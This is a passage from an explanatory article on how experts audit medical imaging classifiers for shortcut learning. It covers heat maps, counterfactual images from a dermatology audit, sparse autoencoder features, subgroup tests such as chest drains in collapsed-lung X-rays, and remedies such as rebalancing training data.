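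Concept scores did better in that they revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and did not falsely flag the sound network. They missed the blur even when the researchers tested for it. The scores for ordinary anatomical concepts were similar in faulty and sound networks, so a reviewer who tested only those would have found nothing wrong. A variant that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

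Rankings of training examples worked if the reviewer started from an image that contained the signal, because more of the top-ranked examples then contained it too. However, a common quality check for such rankings, the share of top-ranked examples from the same class as the test image, went up in the faulty networks, so a reviewer who relied on it would have trusted the faulty networks more.

In the final experiment, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some were told explicitly about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

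| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A useful explanation should lower the faulty model's rating without changing the sound model's. Participants who had not been told about the possible signals gave the faulty model a 3 with any explanation, compared with a 4 when they saw only its predictions. The explanations made people more cautious, but a 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. With training examples, the median rating was 3 for both models, so the examples did not help people tell the two apart. The only participants who rejected the faulty model were those who knew about the possible signals and had concept scores.

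The experiment did not test clinical judgment. The model classified dogs, and Adebayo and colleagues don't report whether any participants had medical training. They report only gender and experience with machine learning, which ranged from no familiarity (52 people) to research in the field (30 people). The results therefore don't show whether a radiologist who looks at X-rays every day would be better at noticing an odd highlight or more likely to see disease in it.

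### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

These results fit together if we separate testing for a suspected flaw from discovering an unknown one. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can choose images that carry the tag, explain the output that goes with it, and define "tag" as a concept. All three kinds of explanation can then provide some evidence, at least if the signal is visible. An auditor with no suspicion has to come across an image that reveals the problem by luck and recognise what it means.

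Finding a shortcut by looking at heat maps can take luck. Suppose 2% of images carry a telltale mark. An auditor who looks at three randomly chosen heat maps has a 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%, chance of seeing the mark at least once. With 100 maps, the chance is 87%. The COVID-19 teams that each published only one to three maps reported no shortcuts. DeGrave retrained the design used by one of those teams and found a large drop in accuracy on outside data.

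Ribeiro and colleagues proposed choosing examples with an algorithm that scores each feature by how often and how strongly it appears in the explanations, then picks a small set of examples that together cover the most important features. This helped online workers choose the better text classifier. The method is harder to apply to images, because a patch in one picture has no obvious counterpart in the next, and the researchers left that problem for later work.

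The COVID-19 audit partly confirmed what DeGrave and colleagues already had reason to suspect. They knew how other groups had assembled their data, they had seen accuracy fall, and they cite the earlier finding that pneumonia models use text on X-rays. Two of them were medical students, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The team advises developers to work with clinicians to identify confounders that a model might use. This seems a better use of clinicians' time than giving them heat maps without context, because suspicions come from knowing how a hospital takes and labels its images.

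### Heat maps or validation

DeGrave and colleagues concluded from their audit that explainable AI is "a prerequisite to clinical deployment", because tests at other hospitals can miss a shortcut that also works there. For instance, a higher proportion of men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, and networks can infer sex from a chest X-ray. A model that used sex as a clue would keep some of its accuracy at the new hospital without detecting any disease.

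In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanations are unlikely to create justified trust, reveal a model's reasoning or reduce bias when a doctor has to decide about an individual patient. They prefer rigorous testing on data from inside and outside the training hospital, and they caution against requiring explanations for clinical use.

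Separating audits from case reviews resolves part of this disagreement. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) report in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that Ghassemi and colleagues accept explanations for understanding a model in general but object to using them for single patients. An auditor can compare hundreds of heat maps, find a pattern and then test it. A doctor with one map has to decide whether a highlighted area makes sense, often by intuition alone.

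Cinà and colleagues defend explanations for individual patients too, but they largely accept the objection for images, where a map that marks a kidney doesn't show whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. They think the objection is much weaker for patient records, where a doctor can judge whether it makes sense for a prediction to depend on blood glucose. They also see no need to choose between explanation and validation. In their view, developers should always validate a model, and explanations could help them discard an implausible one before they spend money on a clinical trial.

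This seems right, but it doesn't show that heat maps should be mandatory. In the COVID-19 audit, the test on outside data first revealed a serious problem, and the maps then helped to identify its causes. The maps also did only part of what DeGrave and colleagues want them to do. They drew attention to patient positioning, a shortcut that carried over between the datasets. DeGrave acknowledges that they were less clear about sex, because signs of it are spread across an X-ray, so the team had to test separately whether a network could learn to detect it. Outside testing and heat maps can therefore miss the same shortcut.

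The wider literature is also divided on whether medical AI must be explainable. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a 2024 systematic review, covers 44 publications, of which 17 argued that explainability is an ethical requirement and 27 argued that it is not. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, which covers 34 publications, found no consensus and no trend over time.

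### Whether specialists read the maps correctly

Much of the recent writing consists of review articles that warn about this problem but do not measure how often specialists make mistakes. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, from 2026, describes an "illusion of interpretability", in which a heat map that agrees with a clinician's expectations may hide a fragile model. Another 2026 review, *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis*, cites studies in which attractive explanations gave clinicians false confidence. It also notes that maps from networks with random settings, which have learned nothing, can look much like maps from trained networks.

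A heat map that marks the right organ is thus weak evidence that the model is sound. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that a broad enough highlight will cover the expected anatomy even if the model is using a shortcut. It recommends a check that needs no medical knowledge. If a slight change to the image moves the highlight without changing the prediction, the map is unreliable.

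In skin cancer diagnosis, a specialist's training could make a misleading heat map harder to spot. Dermatologists look at the border of a mole for signs of melanoma, and some heat-map methods work mostly as edge detectors, whatever the model has learned. A map that traces the border may therefore look like good medical reasoning. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* raises this danger, although in its own experiment most of the techniques failed to pick out the borders and only Grad-CAM picked them out well.

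Some clinical practices already use heat maps for quality assurance. But after a study of their reliability, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School judged them "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions", according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. In a trial published in *JAMA*, heat maps did not significantly protect clinicians from a biased model's advice.

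*Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes*, also from 2026, reasonably suggests that auditors should suspect a shortcut and test for it when heat maps repeatedly mark image borders or other areas outside the tumor. Maps that mark the tumor provide only a hypothesis about how the model works, which also needs testing.

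## Altered images and a model's internal features

A heat map doesn't show which property of the highlighted area affected the model's output. If the map of a skin photograph highlights a mole, the classifier may have responded to the mole's color, its border or its texture. DeGrave tried three popular heat-map methods on a melanoma classifier and learned only that the classifier may focus on the mole, though perhaps not always, depending on the method. Heat maps can't separate many of the signs dermatologists look for because those signs occupy the same patch of skin, and they can't isolate the effect of lighting because it affects the whole photograph.

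A *counterfactual image* is a version of an image altered just enough to change the model's answer. Suppose a classifier labels a mole malignant, but labels it benign in an altered picture with lighter pigment and no brown spots on the surrounding skin. Then the pigment, the spots or both probably affected the answer. An expert can compare the two pictures and describe the difference in medical terms.

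### Making a counterfactual image

A person can make a counterfactual by hand, as in the COVID-19 audit, where researchers moved a marker from one X-ray to another. That requires a suspicion about the marker. A network trained alongside the classifier can produce changes nobody had thought of. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used such a network to audit five skin-cancer classifiers. Its training went roughly as follows:

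1. Take a photograph and choose a target score for the classifier, from clearly benign (0.05) to clearly malignant (0.95).
2. Have a network called the generator redraw the photograph.
3. Run the classifier on the new picture. The classifier itself stays fixed, and the generator incurs a penalty if the score misses the target.
4. Have another network, the discriminator, estimate whether the picture is real or redrawn. The generator incurs a penalty if the picture looks redrawn.
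5. Have the generator convert the picture back to the original. Any difference from the original photograph adds a penalty, which discourages unnecessary changes.
6. Adjust the generator to reduce the total penalty, and repeat with other photographs.

The total is a weighted sum:

penalty = (looks redrawn) + 3 × (fails to restore the original) + (misses the target score)

The team chose the weight of 3 by judgment. The method's developers had suggested 100, but the team lowered it until people could see the alterations.

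In one example, a smartphone app scored a lesion at 0.82, where anything above 0.5 counts as malignant. The generator's benign version of the image scored 0.08 and its malignant version scored 0.94. The two versions differed in the lesion's pigment and in dots on the surrounding skin.

### The dermatology audit

The five classifiers were:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of an academic classifier whose developers had described its performance as "dermatologist-level"
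- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier with a later version approved for the European market
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), two smartphone apps for the public
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition

The audit tested how five classifiers separated melanomas from harmless look-alikes. It used 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. The team trained a separate generator for each classifier on each collection, ten in all, and each took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card.

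Two board-certified dermatologists from the research team evaluated the images. They rejected pictures with visible flaws, which left 192 photographs. For each photograph and each classifier, they saw a benign and a malignant version side by side, without knowing which was which. They chose the one that looked more like melanoma, then recorded every difference they noticed and its direction. At first they described the differences in their own words. After each dermatologist had evaluated 100 pairs, the team grouped these descriptions into a menu, but the dermatologists could still type new ones.

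Twenty pairs took about half an hour. At that rate, the 960 pairs would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours, which seems reasonable for a product that many patients will use.

| Difference between the two versions | Effect on the classifiers | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Usually more malignant | Dermatologists use it |
| More colors in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Dermatologists use it |
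| Irregular pigment network | More malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Dermatologists use it |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | More malignant, most clearly for SIIM-ISIC | A specific sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Direction depends on the classifier | May reflect sun exposure or age, but in no diagnostic guideline |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in clinical ones | May indicate the place on the body |
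| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant in clinical photographs | Unclear: shadow, a larger lesion or skin tone |
| Pinker image | Direction depends on the classifier | Almost certainly a shortcut from lighting or camera settings |

In most pairs, the dermatologists noted that one version had a darker lesion, the most common difference. They generally agreed with the classifiers about which version looked more malignant. The exception was ModelDerm, which had no dermoscopic images in its training data. On those images, it agreed with the dermatologists less often than chance and treated darker pigment as a sign that a lesion was benign.

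The pink tint was the easiest finding to check because a program can change color without changing anything else. The team shifted the color of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the classifiers again. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. The largest average change in score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same mole could therefore get a different diagnosis at a clinic with different lamps.

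The evidence for the other attributes is weaker. No available tool could reliably add an irregular pigment network to a lesion without changing anything else, so those findings depend on the generator. The team also tried three ways of changing brightness to find out whether the darker surrounding skin reflected lighting or skin tone, but the results conflicted and didn't settle the question. The distinction matters because these classifiers may work less well on dark skin.

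Some of the classifiers' mistakes were medically reasonable. Scanoma labeled a benign lesion malignant partly because of its irregular pigment network, and the dermatologists on the team would have ordered a biopsy for the same reason. But another of its false alarms depended partly on the lack of a net-like texture in the surrounding skin, which is probably irrelevant.

The audit is good evidence that specialists can discover a shortcut without suspecting it first. The two readers usually agreed on whether an attribute mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. Nobody planted known faults, so the audit provides no detection rate. The method can also miss attributes, because generators of this type may have trouble changing the size of a lesion, and features that are rare in the images, such as sutures, may never come up. The classifier may therefore use attributes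 that aren't on the list.

### Changes the classifier never used

The main risk is that the generator changes something the classifier ignores. A dermatologist would then report a shortcut that doesn't exist.

DeGrave's team used a red dot to show that the generator can change features the classifier doesn't use. They trained a classifier on skin images without dots, so it would not have learned to use them. They then put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image in the generator's training data. The original version of the method changed the dot along with the lesion, because its discriminator compared each redrawn picture with real images that had the same classifier score, and a picture meant to look malignant was more convincing with a dot. When the team used a discriminator that checked only whether a picture looked real, the generator didn't change the dot. This safeguard is useful,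 but the team tested it with only one artificial mark.

The risk is greater when a written request, instead of the classifier, determines the change. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a free tool that adds a requested disease to a real chest X-ray. A radiologist and a radiology resident each reviewed 400 altered images without knowing which disease had been requested. They judged 93% realistic, but the study included no real X-rays for comparison, so this figure may be too high. For six of the eight diseases tested, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images.

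The readers also found changes that nobody had requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs (edema), which makes medical sense because heart failure often causes both. But it also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other diseases.

Cooke and colleagues used the tool to test four existing X-ray models. When they added one disease at a time to normal X-rays, all four models changed their scores for other diseases. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another.

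That is plausible, but the unrequested changes complicate it. If a model detects an enlarged heart after an edit for pneumonia, it may be correct, because the edit may also have enlarged the heart. A higher score for hernia after an edit for edema is more suspicious, since the common unrequested additions were enlarged hearts and edema, not hernias. The researchers also warn that edits may leave traces too subtle for a person to see.

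Training a new model on both real and altered images mostly removed these effects and improved its AUC by 3% to 19% in the researchers' internal tests. However, each altered image had only one added disease, and the training introduced a smaller, opposite tendency to underestimate a disease when another was present.

### What pathologists found

Pathology slides raise the same problem, because laboratories stain tissue differently and a classifier can learn the stain. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, built a tool called MoPaDi that separates the two influences, at least approximately. It converts a small square of a slide into a list of 512 numbers, z, and moves that list in the direction, d, that raises the classifier's score for the target class:

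new z = z + α × 512 × d

A diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step, then turns the new list back into a picture. Increasing α produces a series of pictures ranging from the original to the opposite class.

Three board-certified pathologists, joined by a trainee for one task, reviewed series of images altered to move toward a given class. In the most difficult task, the classifier predicted microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some colorectal cancers, with an AUC of only 0.73. As the images moved toward that class, the pathologists saw glands disappear and solid growth and mucus increase. Earlier research had linked these changes to the condition, so the classifier seems to have learned some real pathology.

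Many of the pictures also changed color in ways that reflected differences between hospitals. To separate the effects of stain and tissue structure, the researchers made hybrid pictures with the structure of one version and the stain of the other, and ran the classifier on them. For edits toward instability, structure accounted for a median of 7.4 points of change in the raw score and stain for 1.1. The separation is imperfect because the software that transfers stain may also alter structure.

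The pathologists chose from a prepared list of tissue features. This works well for confirming that a classifier uses known signs, but it leaves less room for unexpected features than the dermatologists' free descriptions did. Žigutytė and colleagues left comparing counterfactuals with heat maps for later work, so the study doesn't show that counterfactuals help pathologists audit a classifier faster or better than heat maps do.

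In a blinded test, four readers mistook 41.7% of the synthetic squares for real tissue, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In eye imaging, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists could not tell altered retinal photographs from real ones but could identify altered cross-sectional scans more often than chance. Realism makes the pictures easier to interpret, but as the red dot shows, it doesn't prove that the classifier used every change in them.

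### Splitting a network's activity into features

A different approach is to examine the list of numbers that makes up a network's internal state. A single number usually responds to several unrelated things, so it means little to a person. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small additional network that rewrites the list as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

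Here x is the original list, each v is a fixed direction that represents one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on the total size of the f values. The penalty keeps most f values near zero. Sparse autoencoders expand data into more numbers, as *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* explains, while ordinary autoencoders compress it into fewer.

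To find out what a feature represents, a person looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly. If they are all X-rays with chest drains, the feature probably represents chest drains. Unlike the concept scores in the previous section, this method doesn't require anyone to suspect chest drains and collect examples in advance.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested whether people could repair a classifier by turning off some of its internal features. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's output and found 67 that mattered. They read the texts that activated each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero.

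The table shows accuracy on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means its answers had no connection to gender. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgment | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
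| Same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing the features by human judgment worked at least as well as using gender labels to choose them. After retraining, the classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data, even though the repair needed no examples of male nurses or female professors.

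But the judges were the researchers, who had built the dataset around gender and so knew what the fault was. Recognising language about women also takes no specialist training. The language model was small, and while reviewing 67 features is manageable, a larger model might need many more. The autoencoders also missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the network's activity, which could still contain a shortcut.

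Removing one suspicious feature may not be enough to change a model's prediction. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers suppressed eight features of an aircraft classifier one at a time, and none of the predictions changed because the evidence was spread over many features. Removing features can also change predictions simply by disturbing the network, so these tests need a control. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) used one for a model that grades prostate cancer. For each pattern of cancer, the researchers compared removing the named features with removing 20 random feature sets of the same size and similar activity.

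### Clinicians as judges of features

Recent medical studies have mostly used software to interpret features. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, had an AI model name the features of a chest X-ray network. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used a language model to describe features. As few as ten features, which a clinician could easily review, recovered up to 87.8% of a network's performance on later tasks.

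In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) automated the decision about which features were spurious. They applied this to a chest X-ray model and trained it not to rely on the features identified as spurious. Accuracy for the worst group rose about as high as it could in their test. A pattern peculiar to one hospital may be harder for software to recognise, since that can take knowledge of how the hospital runs.

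Automated naming can still give a clinician a useful starting point. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) ranked the visual concepts that a general-purpose model used to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the top concepts was "wiring", and the images that activated it most showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. A radiologist would immediately recognize these as signs that a doctor was already worried about the patient. Features could also guide counterfactual images. *SCALE* (2026) describes a method that alters pathology slides toward the typical pattern of a chosen feature, which would let a pathologist see what the feature looks like in tissue.

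None of this measures how well clinicians themselves do the job. There still seems to be no study comparable to that of Marks and colleagues in which radiologists or pathologists must decide which features to remove without knowing what fault was planted.

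## Testing and correcting a suspected shortcut

After studying heat maps or altered images, an expert usually has a suspicion, for example that a model recognises collapsed lungs by the chest drain. Someone has to test that suspicion before the model is retrained or withdrawn. They can measure accuracy separately for patients with and without a drain, try the model at another hospital, add the suspected signal to images or remove it, or alter the patient's skin and photograph it again.

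### Subgroup tests and the chest drain

A *subgroup test* measures a model's accuracy on one kind of case separately. Many of the X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" in hospital archives show patients who already have a drain. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung. Sensitivity is the share of these patients whom the model identifies. The numbers below are invented.

| Patients | Number | Sensitivity | Found | Missed |
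|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 800 | 95% | 760 | 40 |
| Without a drain | 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 86% | 860 | 140 |

The overall sensitivity of 86% overstates the model's usefulness, because doctors have already diagnosed the 800 patients with drains. The model misses half of the other 200, who still need a diagnosis. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, its sensitivity would be 50%.

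*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a real model with this problem. A radiologist looked through the model's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set, where 80% of the collapsed lungs had one. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The invented table suggests why reading the errors works, since patients without drains are 20% of the total but 71% of those missed.

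Experts who read through a model's errors can miss a dangerous subgroup if it is rare. They can instead list the important subgroups in advance and test the model on each, but then they find only problems in the subgroups they thought to list. Testing a hip-fracture model this way showed that its sensitivity was 98.1% overall but 90.0% for subtle fractures. Software can also look for subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used it to group the collapsed-lung images by the model's internal numbers, then compared error rates between groups. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a group with many errors and 84% of those in a group with few. The same method did not produce useful groups on a set of bone X-rays. According to *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), the standard practice is to divide patients by recorded details such as age and sex. That would probably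 not have revealed the drains.

A gap between subgroups doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, because lung collapses without a chest tube may be smaller and harder to see. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) partly tests this explanation, because one of its analyses covered only small collapses. Most of the models did well on images with a chest tube. On images without one, no model did better than chance when the researchers kept the network fixed and trained only a simple final layer. Size alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

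A small gap in performance with and without the suspected shortcut can also mislead. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a final layer on top of MedCLIP, a network that had learned from X-rays and medical text. They got an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But software had supplied the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and three of the five images the team inspected by eye showed a drain despite being labelled "no drain". Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are a reason to interpret the small gap with caution.

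The team grouped all patients, with or without a collapsed lung, by whether they had a drain, which may also hide a shortcut. A model that relied only on drains would give everyone within a group about the same score, so its AUC would be near 0.5 in both groups, with no gap between them. A separate check should therefore test whether patients with a drain but no collapsed lung get more false alarms.

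Subgroups can also be too small to test. In a Spanish dataset that Pedersen and colleagues used, the test set had only four collapsed lungs from one of the two makes of scanner.

### Data from another site

An accuracy drop at another hospital, like the one in the pneumonia models trained partly at Mount Sinai, suggests that a model has learned something local. But the drop could also occur because the new hospital has different patients or labels its cases differently. Steady accuracy is only weak evidence that a model isn't using a shortcut, since a shortcut such as a chest drain works at nearly every hospital.

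Two studies of whether networks can predict a patient's race got different results when they tested the predictions on data from other institutions. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that predictions from heart ultrasound did not carry over well, and seem to have relied on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that predictions from X-rays stayed accurate. If a disease model relied on the signal in those X-rays, a test at a second hospital could easily fail to reveal the problem.

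### Adding or removing the signal

A more direct test changes the suspected signal and leaves the rest of the image alone. Adebayo and colleagues used such a test to check their models for the planted tags, stripes and blurs. They call the result the *spurious score*, the share of images from other classes that switch to the suspect class when someone adds the signal:

spurious score = P(suspect class after adding the signal | another class before)

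Suppose a bone-age model puts 200 untagged hand X-rays in the older age groups. Someone then pastes a hospital tag onto each, and the model labels 176 of them "before puberty". The score is the fraction that switched, 176/200, or 0.88.

Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as sound if it scored below 0.1. These cut-offs gave them two clearly different sets of models on which to test explanations, but they make poor safety limits. A model that scores 0.3 would count as neither faulty nor sound, yet a hospital should worry if a tag alone can change three in ten of the model's answers.

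The score counts only changes in the predicted class. If a tag raises the predicted probability of a disease from 5% to 45%, the class may stay the same, but the increase could matter a great deal to a hospital that uses the probabilities to decide whom to treat first. The test also needs a control, such as the random patches of the same size in the COVID-19 audit.

A patient's posture is harder to edit into an image than a tag, so Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, used an image generator to change the view of an X-ray. The beam can pass from back to front through a standing patient or from front to back through one lying down. They simulated ten strengths of correlation between the view and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and trained a model to detect the fluid at each strength. The share of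 the models' answers that changed with the view rose from 11% with no correlation to 47% with the strongest. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten models, so it did little to reveal their reliance on the view.

The model with the 11% rate had no reason to use the view, so some of those changes probably come from the generator. In the team's checks, a separate classifier recovered the right label for fluid in 73% of images after a change of view, compared with 83% after a change of age. Changing the view may therefore sometimes alter the signs of fluid too. An auditor should compare a suspect model's rate with that of a model that had no opportunity to learn the shortcut.

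### Marking the skin with surgical ink

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* used a physical test, comparing photographs of lesions taken before and after the skin was marked. Because the markings were real, flaws introduced by an image generator can't explain the results. The researchers also cropped the marked images to show little more than the lesion.

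| Images | Melanomas found (of 23) | Harmless moles correctly cleared (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 (95.7%) | 90 (84.1%) | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 (100%) | 49 (45.8%) | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 (100%) | 104 (97.2%) | 0.993 |

False alarms more than tripled, but the AUC fell by less than 0.05, so the AUC alone would have made the ink look like a minor problem. AUC depends only on how the model ranks the lesions, and the ink seems to have raised most of the scores together. Melanomas still mostly ranked above harmless moles, but many moles now scored above the classifier's fixed cut-off.

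The classifier did better on cropped images than on images that never had ink, so cropping must have removed or changed something else that affected it. The comparison between marked and unmarked skin is therefore better evidence about ink. The study included only 23 melanomas, so it provides little evidence about whether marks also affect the detection of cancer.

Few suspected shortcuts can be tested this way. For example, researchers can't insert a drain into a healthy patient to see how a model's output changes. The result also applies only to the kind of mark the researchers tested, and a clinic would still have to count how many of its own photographs contain ink.

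### Signals that experts cannot see

Radiologists widely believe that it is almost impossible to tell a patient's race from a medical image. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, and reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

They looked for a visible explanation and did not find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. Removing the information in the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, made little difference. In most cases the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole, and they still succeeded on images filtered so heavily that a person could no longer make out any anatomy.

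This rules out several of the methods above. A radiologist cannot crop out a signal that is present in most of the image, or look at an altered X-ray and confirm that only the signal has changed. But a subgroup test still works, because it requires only a record of each patient's race. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier research in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients.

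Such a gap needs further investigation, since a network can contain information about race or sex without using it to diagnose disease. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, propose a way to look for actual use. For a suspicion about sex, it works as follows:

1. Train one network to predict the disease from data balanced by sex, and another to predict sex itself.
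2. Make heat maps for these two networks and for the model under test.
3. Divide the images into regions and rank the regions by their typical importance to each network.
4. Check whether the tested model's ranking resembles the sex network's ranking more than the balanced network's ranking does.

The measure rose and fell with the strength of the correlation the researchers put into the training data. They acknowledge that it is evidence only of resemblance. It also depends on heat maps, which have the weaknesses described earlier. With this method, experts don't need to see the shortcut themselves. They contribute by knowing which patient characteristics accompany a disease or its treatment, and therefore which ones to test.

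### Implausible correlations that are real

Experts can also object to a pattern that is sound. Gichoya and colleagues mention that other groups have predicted sex, high blood pressure and smoking from photographs of the retina. An eye specialist who saw a model use such photographs to estimate heart risk might well have dismissed the pattern as an artefact. If the team had then removed the pattern, the model would have lost real information about the patient.

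The view of an X-ray, a more ordinary case, can reflect how ill the patient is as well as how a technician took the picture. Xing and colleagues point out that patients with severe fluid around the lungs are less mobile, so hospitals more often X-ray them lying down. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) makes a related criticism of methods that separate "relevant" from "spurious" features. These methods assume that the spurious features have no bearing on the task, which may not always be true.

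Not every real correlation is worth keeping. Chest drains are correlated with collapsed lungs, but they are useless for diagnosing one because doctors insert the drain after the diagnosis. As with the birds and their habitats, whether to keep the correlation depends on the task. A model that predicts how long a patient will stay in hospital could reasonably use the drain.

It therefore seems best to treat an expert's veto as a hypothesis. The team can check whether the signal is available before the decision the model is meant to support, and whether the correlation holds at other hospitals. It can also train the model with and without the signal and compare the two versions on patients from elsewhere. If the version without it does clearly worse there, the expert may have been wrong, as the intensive-care clinicians in the earlier rule-rating study seem to have been about high blood urea.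 Posture is a borderline case because it carries information, but a doctor at the bedside already knows whether the patient can stand.

### Choosing a remedy

A team that has confirmed a shortcut can collect new data, rebalance its existing data, retrain the model on corrected examples, or restrict how people use the model.

The obvious way to rebalance is to show the model the rare combinations more often. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested this on chest X-rays. They selected training images so that sex matched the presence or absence of pleural effusion in 95% of cases, then tested the models on images in which the relationship was reversed. They compared rebalancing with methods that change the network. One of these splits the network's internal state into two lists of numbers, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for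 sex, and penalises any statistical dependence between them:

total penalty = classification error + λ × dependence(z₁, z₂)

Here λ sets how much separation counts relative to accuracy. The table gives AUCs for detecting effusion.

| Training method | Original test images | Relationship reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Separation (distance correlation) | 0.79 | 0.49 |
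| Separation (mutual information) | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Rebalancing and separation (distance correlation) | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The untreated model did slightly worse than chance when the correlation with sex was reversed in the test. Rebalancing alone recovered most of the lost performance, and the combined method added almost nothing. The combined method helped more on retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern, where it scored 0.98 on the reversed test, compared with 0.90 for rebalancing alone and 0.74 for the untreated model. A hospital with limited resources should probably try rebalancing first, but the method requires a shortcut label on every training image and some examples of the rare combinations of shortcut and diagnosis.

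Boland and colleagues avoid most of that labelling. They train a "teacher" network on a small set of images that people have selected to be free of the shortcut. They then train a "student" network on the large contaminated set and penalise it at several layers for departing from the teacher's predictions. In their chest X-ray experiment, the clean set was a fifth of the training data, about 580 images. A radiologist who spent 30 seconds on each image could check them in about five hours.

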